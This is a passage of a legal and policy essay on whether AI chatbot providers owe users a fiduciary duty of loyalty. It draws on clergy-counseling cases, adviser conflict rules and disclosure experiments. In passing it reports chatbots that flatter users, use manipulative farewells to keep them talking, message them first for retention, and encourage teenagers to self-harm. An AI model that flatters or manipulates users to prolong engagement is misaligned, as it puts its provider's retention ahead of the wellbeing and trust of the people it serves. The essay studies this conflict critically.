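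In *F.G. v. MacDonell* (1997), the Supreme Court of New Jersey let a parishioner sue her Episcopal rector for breach of fiduciary duty. She alleged that he had drawn her into a sexual relationship during counseling. According to LexPlug's *F.G. v. MacDonell*, a fiduciary claim avoids the entanglement between government and religion that a malpractice claim would create. Sanford Brown, the chancellor of a regional Methodist conference, would have preferred the court to reject any liability "based on trust standards", according to United Methodist News Service's *New Jersey court decision may influence other clergy sexual misconduct cases* (1997).

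F.G. also sued the assistant rector, Harper, whom she had told about the relationship and turned to for counseling instead. Her claim against him is closer to the usual conflict of interest, because he was counseling her while dealing with a scandal in his own church. According to Quimbee's summary of *F.G. v. MacDonell*, she alleged that he persuaded her to let him name her to the congregation, then did so in letters and sermons that misrepresented what had happened. A sermon is religious speech, however, and the justices sent this claim back to the trial court to determine whether it could be decided without interpreting church doctrine.

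In *Sanders v. Casa View Baptist Church* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and allowed a malpractice claim as well. According to Young and Griffith, two physicians who write about clergy liability, the court upheld a finding that the defendant's counseling as a whole, and not only his sexual misconduct, was essentially secular. The plaintiff recovered punitive damages for both breach of fiduciary duty and malpractice in marriage counseling. Most conversations with a general-purpose assistant are secular too, so the religious objection to judging the quality of its advice would seldom apply.

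### Courts that refused such claims

New York courts have been less receptive. *Establishment Clause Extended to Non-Ordained Clergy Member* (2014) describes *Langford v. Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn*, in which a parishioner alleged that an affair with a priest had developed during spiritual counseling. An appeals court voted 3–1 to uphold the dismissal of the claims, including negligence and breach of fiduciary duty. The court reasoned on the negligence claim that any attempt to define a priest's duty of care to a parishioner would entangle the courts with religion.

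Courts that accept fiduciary claims against clergy generally look for more than an ordinary relationship between pastor and parishioner. In a survey of precedents that Church Law & Tax reproduces, one court found that judges gave weight to formal pastoral counseling. The survey also includes an Iowa federal case in which the court dismissed the fiduciary claim.

Even in Colorado, unequal power does not create a fiduciary duty unless the stronger party has also assumed one, according to a later ruling described in Church Law & Tax's *Recent Developments in Colorado Regarding Sexual Misconduct and Fiduciary Duty*. A claim by a student who became attached to a homework assistant might fail that test, but a provider that invited people to confide in its companion would have a harder time denying that it had assumed a duty.

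In *Fiduciaries in Priest's Clothing*, Richardson (2023) argues that clergy who give religious guidance are fiduciaries only in some circumstances. In his view, courts should examine the facts of each relationship instead of asking how closely a pastor resembles a secular counselor. Likewise, a company does not take on the duties of a pastor or therapist just because its chatbot sounds like one.

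### The interest in keeping a congregant

*Destefano*, *Moses*, *F.G.* and *Sanders* all arose from sexual relationships. Courts have also long undone large gifts that religious advisers obtained through undue influence. But none of the four decisions held a church liable for wanting to keep a congregant, the interest most like a chatbot company's interest in engagement.

In the nearest case, California's Supreme Court ruled 6–1 in 1988 that two former members of the Unification Church could take fraud claims to trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. They alleged that recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used subtle "mind-control" techniques to convert them. The court held that the state may restrict religiously motivated conduct but not belief. A company would resemble those recruiters if it lied about training its chatbot for engagement,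 but not if it was open about it. A pastor who simply urged the woman to stay in his congregation would not resemble them either.

The law has good reasons to leave a pastor alone when he counsels a woman from his church. She knows he wants her in church on Sunday, and persuading people to stay is a large part of what religious freedom protects. Neither reason helps a secular company much, because its users may not know about its retention metric, and the metric is not a religious belief.

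Since many Americans already trust AI's spiritual advice, churches may want to run their own assistants. A church assistant that told the woman her faith forbids divorce would have strong constitutional protection. The church would have a weaker religious argument for timing reminders to reach her when she is loneliest, unless it could show that the reminders were part of its religious practice.

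The sexual exploitation cases are also relevant to the argument that chatbot users choose to keep talking. Edna Destefano and Mary Tenantry were adults who took part in the relationships, yet the courts let their claims proceed. Similarly, if a provider has encouraged a user's dependence, the user's willingness to continue is weak evidence that the provider has treated them loyally. But a counselor who has sex with a client is always in the wrong, while a long conversation with a chatbot may do the user good, so the user's choice should count for more than it would in a case like *Destefano*.

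Biased advice is also much harder for a court to judge than sexual exploitation, because the judge would have to evaluate the advice itself, which most courts have refused to do in clergy cases. A court would avoid much of this difficulty by examining the provider's training targets and reminder schedules, just as the Colorado court avoided theology by looking at what the priest had done.

### The three professions compared

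The rules for licensed pastoral counselors and other clergy differ so much that the two groups need separate rows, as do investment advisers and brokers.

| Profession | Whom the rules bind | Main bans | What disclosure or consent can cure | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | Licensed practitioners and members of professional associations | Taking a case despite an interest likely to impair the work; exploiting clients; continuing therapy the client no longer needs | Very little; the psychologists' conflict rule has no exception for consent | Licensing boards, associations, and clients who sue for malpractice |
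| Investment advisers | Firms and individuals paid for advice about securities | Conflicts without informed consent; advice against the client's best interest | Most conflicts, if the client can understand them; the best-interest duty remains | Mainly the SEC |
| Brokers | Firms and their employees when they make recommendations to retail customers | Putting their own interest first; excessive trading; time-limited sales contests for particular securities | Many of the firm's own conflicts, but not sales contests | The SEC, FINRA and state regulators |
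| Licensed pastoral counselors (Kentucky) | License holders only | Exploiting trust and dependency; furthering their own interests; continuing without clear benefit; payments for referrals | Ordinary fees; an unavoidable second relationship requires precautions | The state licensing board |
| Other clergy who counsel | Association members and credential holders under the codes; in some states, clergy who undertake to counsel | Under the codes, exploitation and conflicts of interest; in court, mainly sexual exploitation | Some second relationships under the AACC draft, but never sexual ones with current clients | Churches, associations and, in some states, courts |

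## When a chatbot provider would owe its users loyalty

The Colorado priest in *Destefano* became a fiduciary by undertaking to counsel a married couple, although no licensing board had authority over him. Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that a chatbot provider can similarly take on a duty of loyalty through how it designs its product and invites users to rely on it.

Fiduciary duties can come with a status or arise from the facts of a relationship. Anyone who becomes a trustee owes loyalty to the trust's beneficiaries from the first day, even if they have never met. Where no such status applies, a court looks at how the parties dealt with each other. Lange accepts that chatbot providers fit no existing fiduciary category and argues from the facts.

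Courts have no fixed list of relationships that create a duty of loyalty. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, quotes a 1972 New York ruling that describes a fiduciary relationship as one founded on trust in another's "integrity and fidelity". Taken literally, that definition would cover the relationship between a regular customer and an honest car mechanic, so most of the argument is about what else a relationship needs to qualify.

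### From personal data to personal advice

Jack Balkin, an American constitutional scholar, set out the idea of an "information fiduciary" in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). Doctors, lawyers and accountants collect sensitive information from clients and owe them care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users similar duties. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he presented these duties as a way to restrain online companies without violating the constitutional protection of speech.

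Balkin extended the idea to AI in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), which counts the operators of AI agents among information fiduciaries. He also warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person inside the program has good or bad intentions. He concludes that the law should address the people and organizations behind the machine.

More than a dozen Democratic senators backed a bill based on Balkin's proposal in 2018, but the idea never took hold in law. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) attributes this to the proposal's focus on digital platforms. Marks argues that platforms lack a defined purpose, and that their users neither delegate anything meaningful to them nor become vulnerable by trusting them as they would an adviser. He argues that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the features that platforms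 lacked.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?*, by the computing researcher Jacob Erickson, also departs from Balkin. Erickson argues that the duty comes from designing a chatbot to act like a human adviser, by signaling understanding, attentiveness or competence. A chatbot that deleted every conversation daily would collect little data, but its provider could still owe the duty. Erickson expects the objection that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer or a stove, and that tools owe nobody loyalty. He replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot, and that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, can give personal guidance on every part of its user's life.

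### Lange's four premises

Lange's argument is the most complete of these, and it has four premises:

1. The provider has discretion over interests that matter to the user's welfare, such as her mental health, her decisions and her time.
2. The user cannot check how the provider uses that discretion, or adequately protect herself against it.
3. Her reliance on the provider grows as she keeps using the assistant.
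4. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for her, the provider undertakes to act for her, and she reasonably relies on that.

The undertaking makes the relationship fiduciary. The first three premises would not be enough without it, because they are also true of many employers.

In Lange's account, a provider that meets all four conditions owes its users duties of loyalty, care, candor and good faith. Candor requires the provider to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including when it changes the assistant. Good faith limits the purposes for which the provider may use its control.

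Lange thinks a developer can breach good faith even when it is trying to help users. In Lange's example, a developer makes its assistant push back on users more often because it thinks this is better for them. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance, so it is neither disloyal nor secretive. Lange still considers this a breach if the developer imposes its own view of the user's good without her authorization. Providers would therefore have to be careful about how they correct their assistants' flattery. A provider that had found a pattern of harm would have a stronger case for changing the assistant than one that only disapproved of how people used it.

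Under this account, a provider either is a fiduciary or is not, but its duties become more demanding the more the product is designed for support or sensitive advice, the more it invites users to disclose, and the longer it is meant to keep them. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant ordinarily meets the threshold for fiduciary duties once someone has used it for months, configured it and entrusted it with personal context.

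### Control, vulnerability and reliance

The premise about discretion is the easiest to defend. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app, and users returned to companions they described as cold and distant. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) uses this case to show that the company is a third party to what looks like a conversation between two. A person can confront a friend who becomes dismissive, but a Replika companion had not made the decision to change and could not reverse it.

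Lange argues that a provider sets, revises and can withdraw the range of replies its model can give, which answers a provider that might object that it does not choose individual replies. Lange's argument seems right, since Meta and Chai changed how long people talked to their chatbots without employees writing the replies.

Users' inability to check what a provider does also gives the law a reason to protect them, but it does not determine which duty the provider should owe. Drivers cannot inspect the software in their brakes, and the law protects them by making manufacturers liable for defects, without making manufacturers fiduciaries. Chatbot users can also switch products or read independent tests. However, switching means giving up an assistant that remembers their circumstances, and tests of a few hundred conversations cannot reveal why one particular reply discouraged someone from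 joining a support group.

The evidence on growing reliance is mixed. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of it within three weeks among users of a flattering chatbot. Lange also cites research on a companion app. After the provider changed the app without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in a user forum rose roughly fivefold. But most people ask chatbots about ordinary things, and a music service doesn't become a listener's fiduciary by learning her tastes over the years. The premise holds for only some of a product's users, so it is an awkward test to apply to a whole company.

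### Whether a warm tone is a commitment

The fourth premise is the weakest, because polite language is often just part of good service. A hotel receptionist is warm too, and nobody thinks the hotel has promised to put a guest's interests ahead of its own. The same may be true of an assistant that sounds like a friend when it writes "I'm here for you" at midnight.

A duty based on tone would also be easy to avoid. A provider could train a curt, businesslike assistant to leave something unresolved in every answer so that people came back. The duty would miss that assistant despite the provider's conflict of interest, but would cover a kind assistant whose provider had no retention target and so no such conflict. Penalizing warmth might also just produce colder chatbots.

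Lange relies on more than tone, though. The assistant continuously solicits reliance by expressing constancy and concern for the user's interests. An offer to work out a plan for the separated woman's $60,000 and return to it next week is much closer to an undertaking than a sympathetic opening line is. The assistant's memory strengthens the case because the provider has built a product that can act on the offer.

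A duty of loyalty also depends on what the provider has undertaken to do. When a user asks the assistant whether to join the support group, she might reasonably expect that the provider has not trained it to favor answers that keep her at home. She does not expect the provider to give up all revenue for her sake, but this narrower commitment is enough for a duty of loyalty.

### Whether the terms of service can disclaim it

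Suppose the woman accepted terms stating that the assistant is not a professional adviser and that the provider owes her no fiduciary duty. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically holds parties to undertakings they make through their conduct, even when their contract says otherwise. Marks would not allow boilerplate terms to disclaim the duty, because a company could then cultivate trust while refusing the responsibility that goes with it.

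Disclaimers can still affect what a user may reasonably expect, much as an investment adviser may agree to provide a narrower service. A reminder of the assistant's limits each time she asked about investments would carry some weight, but a clause she scrolled past eight weeks ago would carry less, especially if the assistant has been recommending funds ever since.

A legislature could remove the doubt. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would put fiduciary-style duties on software agents that act for people on online platforms. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), those duties cannot be waived and in effect bind the agents' providers. They would cover an assistant that logs in to the woman's bank to move money, but probably not one that only talks to her about her marriage.

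### One policy for millions of users

A therapist exercises judgment about one client at a time, whereas a provider chooses a training method for everybody. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen raised this difference as an objection to Balkin. They write in *Symposium* that doctors and lawyers give individualized judgments, while Facebook supplies access to a communications network.

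The objection is weaker against chatbots because they tailor their replies to each user. The assistant uses what it has stored about the woman's income to answer her question about her settlement. The rules for robo-advisers also show that automation does not rule out a fiduciary duty. The Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice* suggests that the common law of agency, which covers people who act on others' behalf, could provide a framework for AI advisers.

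A harder problem is that users' interests differ. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a system serving many people has to aggregate their interests. Suppose a provider with a million users considers having its assistant more often suggest calling a friend. The change would help 900,000 of them a little but upset 100,000 who have nobody to call, so no single version would be best for everyone.

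Pension trustees face a similar problem, since retirees may want safe income while younger members want growth. They can be loyal without pleasing both groups, as long as their own interests don't decide the matter. Likewise, the provider could loyally choose either version after weighing what users gain and lose. It would be disloyal if it rejected the new version because the 100,000 were its heaviest users and it feared losing them. Lange leaves the question of how a provider should weigh conflicts between users for later work.

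### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agreed with Balkin that online platforms cause harms that call for legal intervention, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right kind. Pozen summed up Balkin's proposal as "flawed—likely beyond repair" in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019).

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection concerns divided loyalties. Directors of a public company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, and what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders. Khan and Pozen expected the shareholders' interests to prevail. They added that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little economic reason to put users first.

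Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that Khan and Pozen misread the Delaware corporate law on which they based their argument. Delaware directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute gave users a right to loyalty, directors who deliberately ignored it could themselves be liable for acting in bad faith, even if ignoring it made money. Financial companies have shareholders and also owe fiduciary duties to their clients, yet Tuch reports that neither courts nor the companies have identified the conflict Khan and Pozen describe.

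Tuch is persuasive on the legal point, but the economic point still holds, because a binding duty does not remove a company's reason to test its limits. Schwab's robo-adviser, for example, was under a fiduciary duty when it misled clients about their cash. Tuch sees strong self-interest as a reason to impose the duty, since people most need protection from a company that would otherwise act on that interest. That is true, but it also means the duty needs a capable enforcer more than it would in a profession whose members rarely want to break it.

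### Vagueness and structural reform

Khan and Pozen also saw unresolved ambiguities in the theory, and critics often call loyalty duties vague. An engineer told to "act in the user's best interests" has little guidance on how to score a return visit. Tuch concedes that advocates need to be more specific about what the duties require. Lange thinks open-ended standards are unavoidable because providers have such broad discretion.

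Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, suggest making the duty more definite by listing practices that are presumed disloyal and letting companies rebut the presumption. For example, a law could presume that training a chatbot to increase return visits is disloyal unless the provider shows that the extra visits helped users. The provider's engineers would then know which choices need evidence, and the general duty could still apply to unlisted practices.

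Khan and Pozen worried most that the fiduciary label would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms, and that legislators would adopt it in place of stronger measures. In their view, Facebook's market dominance and advertising model did more damage than any lack of loyalty in handling data. Applied to chatbots, their argument would be that lawmakers should limit advertising or break up dominant providers instead of asking them to be loyal.

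Lange responds by applying the duties only to extended use of AI assistants, not to digital platforms in general, and by offering them as a complement to regulation and competition policy. But he also warns that developers could adopt the vocabulary of these duties and claim compliance while leaving the conflict of interest intact, which is close to what Khan and Pozen predicted. A narrow definition cannot stop a company from lobbying against other laws on the grounds that it is already a fiduciary, so much of the duties' effect depends on what other laws a legislature passes.

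### Whether these duties are only contract terms

The law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are default contract terms. On this contractarian view, a duty is part of an agreement because the parties would have chosen it if they had bargained over it. Lange notes the view but does not try to settle the dispute.

On this view, whether a provider owes loyalty depends partly on what loyalty would cost the provider and what it is worth to the user. Suppose serving the woman loyally would cost the provider $3 a month in lost revenue. If the protection is worth $10 a month to her, both would gain from a deal at any price in between, so a court should assume they would have made one. If it is worth only $1 to her, they would have left it out, and a law requiring it would make her pay more than it is worth to her.

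Some users might well accept a more engaging, cheaper chatbot, and their choice matters under the contractarian view. But the woman cannot decide what loyalty is worth if she doesn't know about the provider's retention target or how it affects the replies. She could look for a competitor that promises loyalty, but she couldn't verify the promise. The theory therefore gives some support to a default duty that only a clear and specific agreement could change. It does not support letting a provider avoid the duty through a sentence in its standard terms, unless users understand that sentence well enough to bargain over it.

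### Whether a duty of care is enough

A legislature could avoid the argument about undertakings by imposing only a duty of care. In *It's Time for Accountability* (November 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to show reasonable care through safety evaluations and publish the results. The proposal relies on a duty of care alone, though the group does not argue against a duty of loyalty.

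There is a good case for that choice. Courts have long experience with duties of care, and the worst reported harms, such as chatbots encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, are failures of care whatever the company's motive. A duty of care can apply from the first message, so no one has to decide when a user became dependent. It also covers companies that don't try to increase engagement but failed to test their product.

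A duty of care is less suited to harms that are small, gradual or hard to prove. As the law firm ZwillGen notes, a product can be safe and functional without being loyal.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's own example shows the difference. According to leaked documents, Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Under a duty of care, a regulator would have to show that such messages foreseeably harmed someone. Under a duty of loyalty, it could start with the stated purpose and ask whether Meta had put its own interest ahead of users'. The group's proposal would not protect the separated woman anyway, because she is an adult.

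A duty of loyalty also leaves gaps, because a provider with no retention target could be perfectly loyal and still release an assistant that handles suicidal users badly. Hartzog (2023), answering senators' questions about language models, urged lawmakers to require both loyalty and care, and to make both stricter the more exposed people are. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill includes both duties, so an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment and would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

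If lawmakers could impose only one duty, care would be the better choice because it addresses the gravest injuries and covers every user. But it would not address most of the engagement conflict. A provider that wasted an hour of the woman's evening, or made her slightly less likely to see her friends, would rarely cause harm that a court could measure.

### Three possible triggers

A duty of loyalty could arise when a chatbot claims a professional role, when the provider designs it for companionship, or when it performs a counselor's function in practice. The duty needs some such condition because it would make little sense for a provider to owe it to everyone who asks a chatbot a simple factual question.

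A claimed role is the easiest to prove, because the evidence is in the advertising, the app store listing or the chatbot's own words. It also has the strongest connection to existing law, which often holds people to the roles they claim. But a provider could avoid the duty by calling its app a "wellness buddy" instead of a therapist, even if the app gave the same advice.

If designing a chatbot for companionship triggered the duty of loyalty, the provider would know from the start that it owed the duty, because it makes the relevant choices before anyone uses the product. One such choice is giving the chatbot a persona that expresses affection. However, the duty would cover people who treat a companion app as a game, and it would not cover someone who had confided in a general-purpose assistant for two years.

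The functional trigger depends on what people actually use the chatbot for. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) recommends a version of it for AI agents, modeled on the federal pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The duty would apply when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated, starting in sectors such as health care and finance. Under that test, a provider would owe the woman loyalty when its agent invested her settlement, but not when its assistant discussed her grief.

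A broader functional test would also cover the grief, but it would create uncertainty. A provider might not know that a user had started treating its homework assistant as a counselor, and it would have to examine private conversations to find out. Marks proposes looking at marketing, design, how the system describes itself during a conversation, and how people rely on it. He places systems on a spectrum, from those marketed in a fiduciary's role to those whose users assume an authority the system never claimed. The provider's responsibility is weakest when the authority comes only from the user's assumption.

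Marks disagrees with Genasci Smith and colleagues about whether courts could apply such a test without new legislation. Marks thinks courts could begin now, using the fact-specific inquiry they have long used for new kinds of relationship. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on providers, because agency requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. They disagree partly about which law applies, since a fiduciary duty can exist without agency, as it did for the Colorado priest. With legislation, providers would at least know in advance whether they owed users loyalty.

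### Five cases

The triggers give different results in ordinary and difficult cases.

| Case | Claims a professional role | Designed for companionship | Performs the function in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factual question | No | No | No |
| Eight weeks of nightly talks with a general-purpose assistant | Usually no | No | Yes, after some weeks |
| A "therapist" character that a user created | Yes, if the provider answers for the character's claims | Usually yes | Yes, if people seek counseling from it |
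| An employer's assistant | Only if the employer offers it as counseling | No | Only if staff confide in it |
| A model run at home | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Possibly, but the developer cannot know |

Someone who asks only for the deadline to answer a divorce petition needs a correct answer, and a duty of care covers that. But a single question can call for loyalty if a lot depends on the answer. If the woman opened a new account and asked where to invest $60,000, one biased recommendation could cost her thousands of dollars. Lange's account fits this case poorly because it requires reliance that builds over time, whereas a financial adviser owes loyalty even for a single plan.

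In the eight-week example, only the functional trigger applies, because the assistant never claimed to be a therapist and its provider built it for many uses. The duty has no exact start date, but a provider whose product has stored the woman's fears and the hours when she can't sleep could not easily argue that it had no reason to know how she was using it. The duty would cover the conversations about her marriage and money but not her requests for recipes.

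The exact date when the duty of loyalty begins matters for reminders and memory, which the provider can set separately for each user. It matters less for training, because new and long-term users talk to the same model. A provider that owed loyalty to its long-term users could not train that model to put retention ahead of their interests, and newer users would benefit too.

A "therapist" character raises the question of who is claiming that it is a therapist, the provider or the user who wrote it. Suppose a user of a companion app writes and publishes a character described as a caring therapist with 20 years' experience. The provider can fairly argue that it wrote none of this and that most people recognize fiction. But its model plays the therapist, its app may recommend the character, and it earns money from the conversations. Marks would hold the deployer responsible, because in his view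 a chatbot's own speech can create the duty. A user who invented the character for herself could hardly rely on its credentials, though she might still reasonably expect the provider not to exploit what she told it. The companionship trigger mostly avoids this difficulty because it would apply to the app whatever its characters were called.

When an employer provides an assistant to its staff, the provider's commitments are mainly to the employer, who pays for the assistant and often configures it. Lange limits his argument to voluntary use and leaves employment open. An assistant that processes expense claims would meet none of the triggers. If the employer offered it as confidential support for stressed staff, however, the provider and employer would each bear some responsibility, depending on what each controlled. The most likely conflict would be the employer's interest in learning who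 was thinking of quitting, which has little to do with engagement.

Lange's argument depends on conditions that are mostly absent when someone runs a model at home. After releasing the model, the developer cannot see the conversations, revise the user's copy or send her reminders, and it earns nothing when she returns. The developer's training choices still affect her, since a model trained to keep people talking might tempt her to stay when she says goodnight. That would be a reason to regulate what developers release, but not to treat them as having a continuing relationship with people they cannot identify. If a companion company downloaded the same model and ran it for paying subscribers, that company would have the control and the income, and could owe them loyalty.

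## Disclosing, containing or removing the conflict

Fiduciary thinking ranks the responses to a conflict of interest, and Lange applies this ranking to chatbots. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict by keeping its own interest from influencing its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

A company that trains its chatbot partly on return visits would eliminate the conflict by earning nothing from them. It would neutralize the conflict if it still earned money from return visits but kept them out of every decision about how the chatbot behaves. What stopping would involve is less clear, because the conflicted activity could be the training or the whole product. A company with a general-purpose assistant could drop one training signal and still have something to sell, but a company whose companion app makes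 money from users' attachment might not.

This ranking does not include disclosure as a step. But investment advisers may keep many conflicts if they disclose them, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* treats disclosure as an alternative to eliminating a conflict or declining to answer. Disclosure also takes little effort and leaves the decision to the user, so it is the obvious remedy to test first.

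### Experiments on disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same title. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon students. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

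In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
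| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested values $4.00 higher than advisers with a hidden one. Estimators moved only $2.47 further from the advice after a disclosure. They made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more.

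The differences in pay were only borderline significant. Also, the jars were worth $18.16 on average and most students guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed an estimator toward the right answer. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by having 261 people estimate the prices of Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which made their guesses more accurate, but they still earned less with disclosure than without it (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

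Disclosure made the advice worse, probably for two reasons. Advisers who expect people to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have given a warning may feel freer to mislead. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Among advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, more exaggerated than held back. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

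Sah's experiments found that disclosure can also make clients more likely to follow biased advice. Participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the participant picked the worse option. When these advisers recommended that option, 52% of participants complied if the adviser hid this interest, compared with 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Participants trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse.

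All these advisers were people, so the results may only partly apply to chatbots. A model has no guilt that a warning could relieve, but a product manager might find a retention target easier to defend once the terms of service mention it. A model could also learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. If a notice made users warier and training still rewarded return visits, training would favor replies that overcame the wariness. Users should feel less social pressure, since they can't insult a program, but many people in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment kept talking to a chatbot out of politeness.

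Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that lab experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure backfires, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the perverse effects. But they argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious, and that even disclosed conflicts remain dangerous where bias is unintentional. A chatbot that picked up its bias in training would be such a case. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would help chatbot users only if they could tell which assistant was biased, and people often mistake flattery for objectivity.

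Loewenstein and colleagues also report that people followed bad advice less often when the disclosure came from an outside source, when they decided in private, or when they had time to think. The separated woman could use all three safeguards before moving her $60,000. They would help less with her nightly conversations, because a habit has no single moment of decision when a warning or waiting period would apply.

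### Why a notice about AI does not disclose a conflict

Many chatbots display a notice that the user is talking to an AI, and some state laws now require one. The notice helps keep people from mistaking the program for a human, but it does not disclose how the provider makes money or what the provider rewards in training. The equivalent in the coin-jar experiment would have been a note that the adviser was a student, with no mention of how the adviser was paid.

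The woman has known for eight weeks that she is talking to a program. A notice disclosing the conflict might read, "We consider how often people come back when we choose between versions of this assistant."

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not seem to protect people much. The people in the farewell experiment knew they were talking to an AI companion, and the manipulative farewells still kept them in the conversation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users of a flattering chatbot also knew it was an AI, and they still became less satisfied with their other relationships. Neither study compared people who had seen a notice with people who had not, so a notice may still have some effect.

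Providers could repeat the notice during long conversations. Lange argues that warnings about flattery fail because users forget them or assume the current exchange is an exception. A reminder every few hours would solve the forgetting, but a user who believes this reply is sincere would probably ignore it. Lange concludes that a warning at sign-up is not enough and that the assistant must also be candid in the conversation.

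*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, proposes a more useful kind of disclosure. Providers would state whether they optimize each mode of a chatbot for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and would publish tests showing whether a new release was more affirming than the last in the same scenarios. Auditors would read these documents, though few users would. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure works in areas such as health and safety, it usually works by changing the discloser's behavior. For example, a provider might drop a retention target rather than publish it.

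### Containing the conflict inside the company

Lange proposes four ways to neutralize the conflict, starting with separate teams. A growth team could work on price and marketing, while another team decided which behaviors training rewards, what the assistant remembers and when it sends reminders. The second team would not see retention figures or earn bonuses based on them.

Cain describes this kind of conflict on Wall Street, where investment banks sought business from companies while their analysts recommended those companies' shares to the public. By the end of the 1990s, analysts were issuing 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell". Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed Enron, an energy company, still rated it a buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

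A complete separation would be hard to maintain because the team that sets the assistant's behavior needs some usage data. A sudden drop in use may mean that the assistant has stopped working. A third group could investigate such drops and tell the team only the cause. Launch decisions are a bigger risk, since few company leaders will support a version that loses 3% of weekly users, even if it helps people. The company could require staff to approve or reject a release before anyone sees the retention results.

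Lange's other measures would help a regulator check whether the separation holds. The company would record the reason for each change to the assistant in an audit trail and name the people responsible. If the only recorded reason for a warmer farewell was user ratings, but staff had discussed return visits in internal messages, the regulator would know to investigate that change.

Outside reviewers would examine how the company trains and tests the assistant. Lange wants those who review a provider's monitoring to have full access to training data and cost estimates, authority to publish what they find, and no commercial tie to the provider. Reviewers could hardly be that independent if providers chose and paid them. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because the firms whose bonds they rate can hire and fire them. A regulator could avoid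 this problem by assigning the reviewers and funding them through a levy on the industry.

Reviewers also need evidence about how users' lives are going, which usage figures do not measure. A provider could give two versions of an assistant to random groups and ask people a month later how they were doing. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference the provider wants to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction with social life. If *s* were 1.2 points, detecting that difference would take about 640 people per group, which is few for a large provider. Nonresponse is a harder problem, because the provider would have to follow up people who had stopped using the assistant, some of whom would have left because they were better.

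### Whether engagement can be separated from training

Lange doubts that these measures can work with current methods. He thinks a firm can shield a financial adviser's advice from the commission because the two are distinct, whereas in commercial chatbots the engagement metric is closely tied to what training optimizes. He therefore makes the four measures conditional on engineering progress and says the provider must stop if that progress does not come.

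The contrast with finance is overstated. A broker who earns a commission on every trade profits directly from recommending trades, and regulators have still found ways to limit that. Some of the coupling in chatbots is also a choice. Meta's team chose to use predictions of whether a person would reply within ten minutes, and it could stop using them.

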